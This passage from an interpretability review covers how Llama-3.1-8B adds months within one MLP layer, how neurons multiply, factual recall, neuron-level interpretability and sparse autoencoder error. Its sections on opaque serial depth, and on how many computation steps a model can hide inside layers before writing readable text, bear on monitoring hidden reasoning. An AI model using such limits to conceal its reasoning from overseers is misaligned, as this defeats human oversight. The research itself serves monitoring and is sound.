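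The choice of which layer to edit explains part of the disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so little computation remains after layer 28, and a mixture of Tuesday and Wednesday turns almost directly into a mixture of their output scores. After an edit at layer 2, most of the network can still amplify or suppress differences, and Gupta and colleagues found that the steps grew sharper with each later layer they measured. When Gupta and colleagues used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, they again found steps for edits at layer 2 and smooth changes for edits at layer 28.

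However, the two edits differ in more than their layer. The layer-2 edit moves the day named in the question, while the layer-28 edit moves the answer, at a different token. The test cannot be run at both depths on the same token, because steering the day in the question no longer works by layer 22 and steering at the answer's token does not work before layer 18.

A probe that only names the day works equally well whether the days are stored as seven separate points or along a continuous ring. The difference matters for steering, because a setting halfway between Monday and Tuesday in an early layer probably does not mean Monday night. The web excerpts all ended in the name of a day, so none ended in a word like "weekend", which Engels and colleagues did find in a gap between the points. Days of the week also have only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that vary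 continuously, such as colour, fill the curves that researchers draw through them.

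## Adding months: a sum computed inside one MLP layer

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Most of the addition happens in a single MLP layer, layer 18 of 32. A model that stores the months on a circle could also reach February by turning August halfway around the circle, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use this method.

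The model's mistakes are evidence against rotation. Feucht and colleagues asked it to add between one and 24 months to each month of the year, and asked similar questions about weekdays and hours. They then separated the questions whose answers fall in the same year, week or day from those that wrap around to the start.

| Task | Questions | Accuracy | No wrapping | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
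| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Plain addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

If a model added months by rotating around a circle, four months after November would be no harder to compute than four months after January, because the step from December to January is like any other. Llama was also bad at explicit questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod 12?" but did better when the same calculation was about months.

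### Where the answer first appears

The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. Attention copies the offset to that token at about layer 15 and the month by layer 18. To find where the residual stream held each quantity, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which patches the stream along a few directions. Training selects these directions so that the swap changes the model's answer in the intended way. For example, swapping only the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

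The experiment on months used 3,584 pairs of questions for training and 512 others for testing. Just before the layer-18 MLP, swapping eight directions for the starting month changed the answer correctly 93.4% of the time, and swapping another eight for the offset did so 97.5% of the time. Just after the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping an eight-dimensional subspace for the answer now worked 85.2% of the time. The fall shows that changing the starting month no longer changed the answer, as one would expect once the model has used it, but does not prove that the month had disappeared from the residual stream.

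Probes found the circle of months at the token "August" in every layer, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. For several layers before that, the model represented the answer in a form that somebody looking for the month circle would have missed.

### Fourteen instead of February

Feucht and colleagues identified the form of the sum by patching between different tasks. They ran the model on "6+8=" and copied the relevant part of its layer-18 activation into a question about months. If the later layers take a number as input, they should turn 14 into February whatever the month question was. They did so about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. Across months, weekdays and hours, patching gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

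Patching in the other direction revealed the sum itself. When the activation for "six months after August" was copied into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Over 60% of these swaps gave the expected sum or the sum plus 100, such as 114. Perhaps the model does not represent the hundreds digit when it counts months. No swap made it answer with the name of a month. The activations also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March.

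These swaps help explain the wrapping errors. Llama can often add correctly but then fail to convert the sum to a month. It gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but a swap into an addition prompt shows that it had reached the right sum, 30. For the month questions it answered wrongly, the swap recovered the right sum 63% of the time.

The cross-task swaps are also less vulnerable than most to the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, that a flexible map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the model. Feucht and colleagues used linear maps and trained them on each task separately, so the training never rewarded a map for turning a month question into the number 14.

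The account fits weekdays less well. The sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5, and a later experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues suspect this is because weekdays have no agreed numbering, but they do not claim to understand how Llama counts them.

### Adding by turning

Interpretability researchers had seen addition by angles before. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. The network turned each number into sines and cosines at five frequencies, then combined these into the sines and cosines of the sum. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

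*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found related codes in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each number had a position on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line. The paper calls this combination a helix.

Each circle is a Fourier feature. With period $T$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. For August plus six:

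| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Angle for the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, … |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, but it cannot tell 14 (February) from 4 (April) or 24 (December), so the model also needs a longer period. Period 10 already determines whether a number is odd or even, but period 2 puts neighbouring numbers on opposite sides, which makes them hard to confuse. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons in layer 18 that handle odd and even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

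Angles do not add when a weighted sum adds their sines and cosines. The cosine of a sum needs products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For period 10, with $\alpha = 216°$ and $\beta = 288°$, the right-hand side is

$$(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) \approx -0.81$$

which is the cosine of 144°, as it should be. If both numbers ran evenly through the ten last digits, $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ would have no correlation with any of the four values that go into it. As with the XOR of two bits, a linear probe could therefore read the result only after a layer had computed it and written it to the stream.

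A model could add positions along the helix's straight line with a weighted sum, which requires no multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models use angles instead because angles are more precise. In a preliminary test on GPT-J, the straight-line code was so noisy that addition along it would have been much less accurate.

### How neurons multiply

A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after it has passed one of them through SiLU. Let one neuron have the sums $p$ and $q$, and let a second have $-p$ and $-q$. Because $\text{SiLU}(p) - \text{SiLU}(-p) = p$, their outputs add up to the exact product:

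$$\text{SiLU}(p)\,q + \text{SiLU}(-p)\,(-q) = pq$$

With $p = \cos\alpha$ and $q = \cos\beta$, the two neurons compute $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$, the first term of the formula for $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$. Eight neurons are enough to compute the sine and cosine of the sum at one period. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 also have gated layers, so they too have the means to multiply.

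Plain ReLU neurons can get the same result, but it takes more of them. Squaring a sum produces a product, since $(p+q)^2 = p^2 + 2pq + q^2$, and a ReLU's nonlinearity has a similar effect. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for modular addition. Each neuron adds a cosine of one number to a cosine of the other, both shifted by random angles, and applies a ReLU. It then adds its output to the score of each possible answer, weighted by a matching cosine. As the number of neurons grows, the unwanted terms average out and the probability of a correct answer approaches 1. Training can produce such solutions too. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that the input to one neuron in a small transformer almost perfectly matches a theoretical construction of this type.

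Kantamneni and Tegmark had not managed to isolate the multiplication in a language model. They found that GPT-J, which has ungated neurons, spread one addition over several layers. MLP layers 14 to 18 built the helix that encodes the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. The helix had less effect on the output in Llama, and they suspected that Llama's gated layers were the reason.

### Twenty-eight neurons

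Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama's layer 18 whose output vectors have a comparatively large component in the answer subspace for plain addition. They set the cut-off by eye at 40% of the vector's length, and 28 neurons exceeded it, about 0.2% of the layer. All the neurons that passed the same test for months, 16 of them, were among the 28. To see how much these neurons do, the researchers set either them or all the others in the layer to zero:

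| Neurons left on in layer 18 | Plain addition | Months, offsets 1–12 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| Only the 28 | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| All except the 28 | 24.1% | 36.8% |
| (Guessing) | 0.5% | 8.3% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks. The additional errors on plain addition came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

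Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes along the Fourier directions for that period. On the hours questions, 17 of them take one number through the gate and the other through the second weighted sum, as the product formula suggests. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, while its other sum responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The remaining neurons mix both numbers in both sums, and all 28 do this on plain addition. Llama therefore doesn't follow the eight-neuron recipe exactly. The neurons produce the correct angle as a group. The six with period 5 each add a vector to the stream, and the total points roughly to the sum's place on the period-5 circle.

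The Fourier features are only part of what the later layers use. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on plain addition, then used the probes' directions to steer the model toward a chosen number on the calendar questions. On average this worked in all the tasks, but only after they made each circle's radius ten times as large as in the original activation. Results varied a lot between questions, and steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

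*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, a follow-up by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion with harder questions. The month's number plus the offset went as high as 96, and Llama's accuracy fell to 36.3%. Todd and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the model only to bring the layer-18 codes for the month and the offset closer to perfect circles, with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as training on the answers themselves (71.9%). But when they copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy was 37.3%, hardly better than before. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Training the circles had evidently changed something outside them that the rest of the model relied on, and a researcher who tracked only the Fourier features would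 have missed it.

### What the rest of the model receives

The 28 neurons are a good example of how information can stay inside a single MLP layer. Llama's layer 18 has roughly 14,000 neurons, which write to a residual stream of 4,096 entries. Later layers, and attention heads that read from this token, receive only the sum of what the neurons write, not the individual neuron values.

Suppose two pairs of neurons compute $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ and $\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and write them along the same direction with opposite signs. Only the difference, $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$, reaches the stream. Neither product has its own direction there, so a linear probe on the layer's output could not recover either one. A later layer could compute the products again if 6 and 8 were still in the stream, but it would have to use its own neurons to do so.

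A value held only in the MLP's neurons therefore lasts for one nonlinear step. A later layer can use the result of that step only if it passes through the residual stream. In Llama, layers above 18 convert 14 into February, so 14 had to be in the stream in some form, and linear probes could read it there.

However, two MLP layers could exchange an intermediate result in a code that no linear probe can read, like the one in the BlueDot network. If the next MLP layer uses the code directly, it takes weighted sums of the normalised stream and applies one nonlinear step, so a nonlinear probe with the same structure and width could compute whatever the layer computes from the code. Training might not find that probe, as the GRUs' onion code showed. If the model takes several layers to decode a result, the probe may need several layers as well.

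In a small Llama model, Štefánik and colleagues found that a number probe trained on one layer worked well on nearly all the others, with the first and last layers as exceptions. They also found that probes trained on ordinary sentences carried over to arithmetic prompts, but not the reverse, which is a reason to train a probe on text similar to the text it will be used on.

### How much can one hidden layer compute?

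One nonlinear step can still be a large step. Llama could have answered all 288 month questions with a lookup table in a single MLP layer. If the stream has one direction that is 1 for August and another that is 1 for an offset of six, the neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{August}} + x_{\text{six}} - 1)$$

fires only when both are present, and it can write "February" directly. With 288 such neurons, the number 14 would appear nowhere. The small transformer of Nanda and colleagues also went straight to the wrapped answer, with no ordinary sum in between. So Llama writes 14 to the stream because of what it happened to learn in training, and another model with the same design might not.

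Lookup tables soon become too big. A question that adds three offsets in a row, each from one to 24, has $12 \times 24^3 = 165{,}888$ versions, more than ten times the number of neurons in the layer. Superposition lets a layer compute more features than it has neurons, but the number is still limited. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that when the inputs and outputs are all in superposition, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such "both are present" features at once. For 14,000 neurons, that is about 14 million, up to a constant factor. The number of features that $n$ neurons can represent can grow exponentially with $n$, so a model can represent far more features than one layer can compute.

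For some functions, no realistic width makes up for a missing layer. A simple example by the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky folds a line again and again. Two ReLU neurons can compute

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result through ten such layers, 20 neurons in all, gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron can change the slope only once, so the same zigzag takes at least 1,023 neurons. Each additional fold adds two neurons to the deep network and doubles the size of the shallow one.

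Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a single extra layer can make this kind of difference. They found functions of many variables that a modest network with two hidden layers can compute, but that a network with one hidden layer can approximate only if its width is exponential in the number of variables. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) extends the result to every fixed depth, showing that some functions need exponentially fewer neurons when the network has one more layer. Both results concern functions that mathematicians constructed for the purpose, and they do not establish that planning, or hiding a plan, is such a function, though a task in which each step depends on the previous one is a natural candidate.

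### Can many layers each hide a step?

Each of Llama's 32 MLP layers can compute intermediate results in its neurons without writing them to the residual stream, so a single pass through the model can contain many hidden steps. These steps cannot form one hidden chain across layers, because layers pass information to each other only through the stream. Someone who reads the stream after each layer can miss what happens within a layer but still has access to everything the layer passes on.

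Long chains of computation in superposition can also accumulate errors, because each step adds a little interference. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed layers that clean up these errors. A deep network using them, with $d$ neurons per layer, can imitate a logical circuit about $d^{1.5}$ wide and very many steps long. The construction is theoretical, but it means that superposition alone does not limit a model to short calculations.

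The number of layers does. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how long a chain of operations a model can carry out before it has to write a token that people can read. They count elementary operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and let independent operations run in parallel. Adding 4,096 numbers then takes 12 steps, because each step adds them in pairs and halves how many are left. An MLP layer that works on vectors of $D$ entries contributes a small multiple of $\log D$, and attention over $T$ tokens adds about $\log T$. For a model with $L$ layers, the total grows as

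$$L\,(\log T + \log D)$$

For the longest permitted input, their upper bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. These are arithmetic operations, and a single weighted sum takes many of them, so these figures don't represent thousands of reasoning steps.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure to open models, with a more specific definition of what counts as readable text. They found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are "within a factor of two of GPT-4" in depth.

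Both measures treat the residual stream as unreadable, so they set an upper limit on what a model can do without writing text, which is much more than it can do without writing to the stream. The gap between these two limits would widen in models that pass vectors instead of words from one reasoning step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues expect some such designs to increase the depth greatly. A person reading the model's text would then miss most of the chain. The intermediate results would still pass between layers as vectors, where a probe could find them if somebody knew what to look for and how it was encoded.

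## Recalling facts: can the neurons inside an MLP layer be read?

Researchers who study addition inside a language model know which intermediate results to look for. Factual recall is harder to study because no rule leads from the name "Michael Jordan" to basketball. The model has to store the connection, and much of the research on where it does so points to the MLP layers. In December 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how a language model gets from an athlete's name to a sport. The team could record and change every neuron involved but could not work out how the neurons together produced the answer.

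### From a name to a sport

The team used about 1,500 athletes with two-token names who play baseball, basketball or American football. It reduced the model's recall of each athlete's sport to MLP layers 2 to 6. These layers take the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector as input, and a linear readout of their output gives the sport. This reduced model was right for 86% of the athletes on a filtered list.

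A weighted sum of the two name vectors could not do this job. Whatever its weights, its scores $s$ must satisfy

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides add up the same four names. If both real players score high for basketball, at least one of the recombined names must score high too. The neurons therefore have to respond to the combination of first name and surname. A single neuron can do this, as the previous section showed for August and an offset of six, but a model that spent one neuron on every known person would soon run out.

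The simplest hypothesis was direct lookup with shared neurons. One neuron might serve both basketball players:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{Michael}} + x_{\text{Tim}} + x_{\text{Jordan}} + x_{\text{Duncan}} - 1)$$

The neuron would also fire for "Tim Jordan". But if many neurons fire for each athlete, and each neuron fires for a different group of athletes, the errors mostly cancel while the contributions to the right sport add up. Every neuron would map the name directly to all the facts about the person, so the five layers would work in parallel and one layer could replace them.

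The experiments contradicted this. When the team replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with its average, performance dropped, especially for paths starting at layer 2, so later layers were evidently using the results of earlier ones. The team also took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and set each neuron in turn to its average. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year the NBA drafted Jordan and the year of an Olympic appearance.

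A further test measured how strongly a neuron responds to the combination of names. With $E$ for its average activation, the team computed

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael other}) + E(\text{neither})$$

This is zero for a neuron that only adds up the names, and positive for one that needs both. Much of the sport signal reaches the output through a single attention head. For the typical athlete, only about 23% of the combined-name effect at this head came from the nonlinear step in the neurons that write directly to it. Most of the rest must have come from earlier layers that had already combined the names. The team warns that this test involved many subjective choices.

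### Hashing, then lookup

A hash function turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. The team's other hypothesis was that the early layers hash names, giving each full name its own vector, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Jordan" no longer share a component. Later layers could then look up facts without confusing the two. Pure hashing would work the same way for names the model has never seen.

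| Prediction of pure hashing | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probes cannot read the sport in the early layers, and then accuracy jumps | Accuracy began at 50% (guessing gives 33%) and rose fairly smoothly, most clearly from layer 4 to layer 5 |
| MLP layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger outputs |
| MLP layers break up the sum of first name and surname | Most outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing it, against 20% to 40% with shuffled weights |

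The last row supports hashing, and the other two rule out its pure form. The remaining hypothesis is a mixture, in which early layers mostly scramble the names but also pass on some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. Almost any result fits this hypothesis. In one experiment, the team removed from each athlete's vector the part that lay in the span of the other athletes' vectors, and a neuron in layer 5 could still pick out baseball players somewhat better than chance. Because the vectors are noisy, a shared "baseball" direction could have partly survived the removal. The team realised this after first taking the result as evidence that the model looks up individuals.

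That neuron, the project's clearest find, ranked a random baseball player above a random other athlete 89.3% of the time. When the team fixed it at its average value, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. The neuron's input weights partly match the direction it writes, so it seems to amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers. But it still ranked the baseball player higher 83% of the time after the team removed that direction and two related ones from its input. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links".

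The team wrote that it had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal. It had ruled out two clear accounts, and the one that remained made too few definite predictions to test. A linear probe could read the sport after these layers, but the team could not explain how the model arrives at it. Later work suggests that even the broad outline of the method varies. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to get from an entity to one of its attributes, and found that these sets often skip layers.

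### An MLP that selects and does not store

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show that an MLP can be essential for recalling facts without storing any. They studied a one-layer transformer that has to memorise random facts. Each of $N$ subjects has one answer for each of $R$ relations, such as birthplace or occupation. In their construction, the subject's embedding contains all $R$ answers, each in its own block of entries, and the MLP only selects the block for the relation being queried.

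A simplified version with two relations and codes made of zeros and ones needs two neurons for each entry of the answer. If $b_i$ and $o_i$ are the $i$-th entries of the codes for a person's birthplace and occupation, the MLP computes

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(b_i + q_b - 1) + \text{ReLU}(o_i + q_o - 1)$$

Attention supplies $q_b$ and $q_o$. The one that matches the relation in the question is 1, and the other is 0. If the question is about occupation, the first term is zero whatever the birthplace, and the second equals $o_i$. The same neurons work for every person, and their weights contain no information about any particular person.

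Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding of $6R\log N + 1$ entries is enough, with an MLP whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. The facts then take up space in the table of embeddings instead of the MLP's weights. Training produced solutions of this kind. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, networks with learned embeddings memorised every fact using 128 entries per embedding, while networks with fixed random embeddings needed at least 512.

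The best evidence that the trained MLP was a selector came from giving it new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the network, drew a new set of random facts, and rewrote the subjects' embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP got a substantial share of the new answers right, which a store of the old facts could not have done. Networks that were too small made errors consistent with this. Between 78% and 84% of their wrong answers were true of the right subject but answered a different question, such as giving an occupation instead of a birthplace, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

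This account can hold only partly in real language models, because a name like "Michael Jordan" is two tokens and neither token's embedding can contain the facts about the person. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure could form in the middle layers. To look for it, they trained a linear probe for each relation on the residual stream at the subject's last token. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia and limited to facts the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the models. These results show that many facts are linearly readable there, but not that the models select them the way the small network does.

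If they do, the two studies describe different stages. A late selector would be easy to understand, and linear probes would show what it selects from. The layers that Google DeepMind examined would come earlier and turn a name into a vector that contains facts about the person. Nobody has explained how that step works.

Ravfogel and colleagues also considered chains such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" A network that answers without writing down the wife's name can either hold a lookup table for all $NR$ facts or store the answer to every possible chain in the subject's embedding. With three steps and 16 relations, that embedding must store $16^3 = 4{,}096$ answers per subject. They prove that any such network faces this kind of trade-off. If the network may write down each intermediate answer, one layer and a short embedding are enough for a chain of any length.

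### What one neuron contributes

The baseball neuron was more or less readable, but the computation it was part of was not. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" because so many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and much of the field moved to SAEs. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A gated neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix topics have expanded from one topic into neighbouring ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which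 doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. A neuron adds the same vector to the stream even when it fires on very different texts, and only the vector's size and sign change. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two topics appear unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They judged each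 contribution by the words it promotes, so this figure is less informative about contributions that no word describes.

They also looked at facts, and usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. This is more encouraging than the Google DeepMind result, though the question is easier, because a list of relevant concepts does not explain how the model combines them.

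### Small circuits

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and compared its scores for "have" and "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the top ones, and set each of the others to its average value. About 100 of the model's more than 400,000 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller.

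This circuit is so small partly because the test is narrow. The average activations still carry whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 100 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their automatic method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The neurons show an intermediate step that the model never writes down, but people chose the 23 neurons and knew what steps to expect. Arora and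 colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The connections between neurons are even harder to read. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons for the grammar task and also restricted which neurons could influence which others. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reproduce a little over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb.

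### How many neurons does a prediction need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay from the same company, Goodfire, measured how many neurons matter on ordinary text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

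They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied and tested how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this test. Strong activations were easier to describe than weak ones and affected the model more.

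*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the count on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons must stay on for a token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about 20 times as high.

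| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A person reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days for a single token of the largest Gemma 3 model. This is consistent with the grammar circuit's 100 neurons, which only had to determine the choice between two verbs while the other neurons stayed at their average values. In the counts by Tigges and colleagues and by inneratom-ai, the neurons had to support the model's whole prediction with the others set to zero.

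The study also gives reasons to doubt the 320 neurons. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. When it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which sends each expert only certain kinds of token. The group has not yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

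### Recording a neuron is not the same as understanding it

Anyone with a model's weights can record the value of every MLP neuron on every token, even when the layer computes a quantity without writing it to the residual stream, as in month addition. The difficulty is interpreting those values. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic a network performs, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see.

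Describing single neurons well removes only part of this obstacle. Each of the 28 addition neurons in Llama can be described simply by a period and a phase, but none of them represents 14, which comes from their sum. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which compares neurons with trained substitutes for an MLP layer, suggests that many concepts without a neuron of their own correspond to a few neurons firing together. A concept spread thinly over many neurons is much harder to find by inspection.

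The result of a computation can be easy to read even when the computation is spread over many neurons. Nobody can say how five MLP layers find an athlete's sport, but a linear probe can read the sport from the residual stream after the last of them. For monitoring only a model's conclusions, the stream may therefore be more useful than the neurons. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Neurons are more useful for finding steps that the stream does not show, such as the separate products inside the addition layer.

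We don't yet know whether any of this holds for unusual behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's two publications, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Average loss is a poor guide to such cases. If a behaviour that appears in one text out of 100,000 depended on many weak activations, setting those activations to zero could destroy the behaviour while barely changing the average loss.

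## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. The reconstruction error matters if the model stores features in it or uses it in a computation, because a researcher who looks only at the SAE's latents will miss those features or that computation.

### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. (Engels also led the earlier work on weekday circles.) For each SAE they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$ itself, which splits the activation into three parts:

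$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + r$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $Bx$ is the linear error, and $r$ is the nonlinear error, the part of the error that no linear map predicts. $B$ was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear map can predict part of the error when an SAE consistently misses the same directions. If no latent covers a direction $u$, the error always includes the activation's component along $u$, and a linear map can copy that component.

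The two parts change differently as an SAE grows. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and SAEs with about 60 active latents per token, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total share of unexplained variance and a flat line to the nonlinear share. With $W$ latents in the dictionary, the total is $0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$ and the nonlinear share is 0.122. These formulas give:

| Latents in the dictionary | Total unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
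|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 131,000 | 25% | 13% | 12% |
| 1 million | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 19% | 6% | 12% |

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, a larger dictionary reduced only the linear error, presumably because it learned features that the smaller one lacked. In other layers, a larger dictionary also reduced the nonlinear error somewhat, though they had fewer SAEs to judge from. Letting more latents be active at once also reduces the nonlinear error. Large SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

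Both the linear and the nonlinear error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the layer-20 activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's loss rose. Adding back either error reversed part of the increase, roughly in proportion to the error's size.

### What the nonlinear error may be

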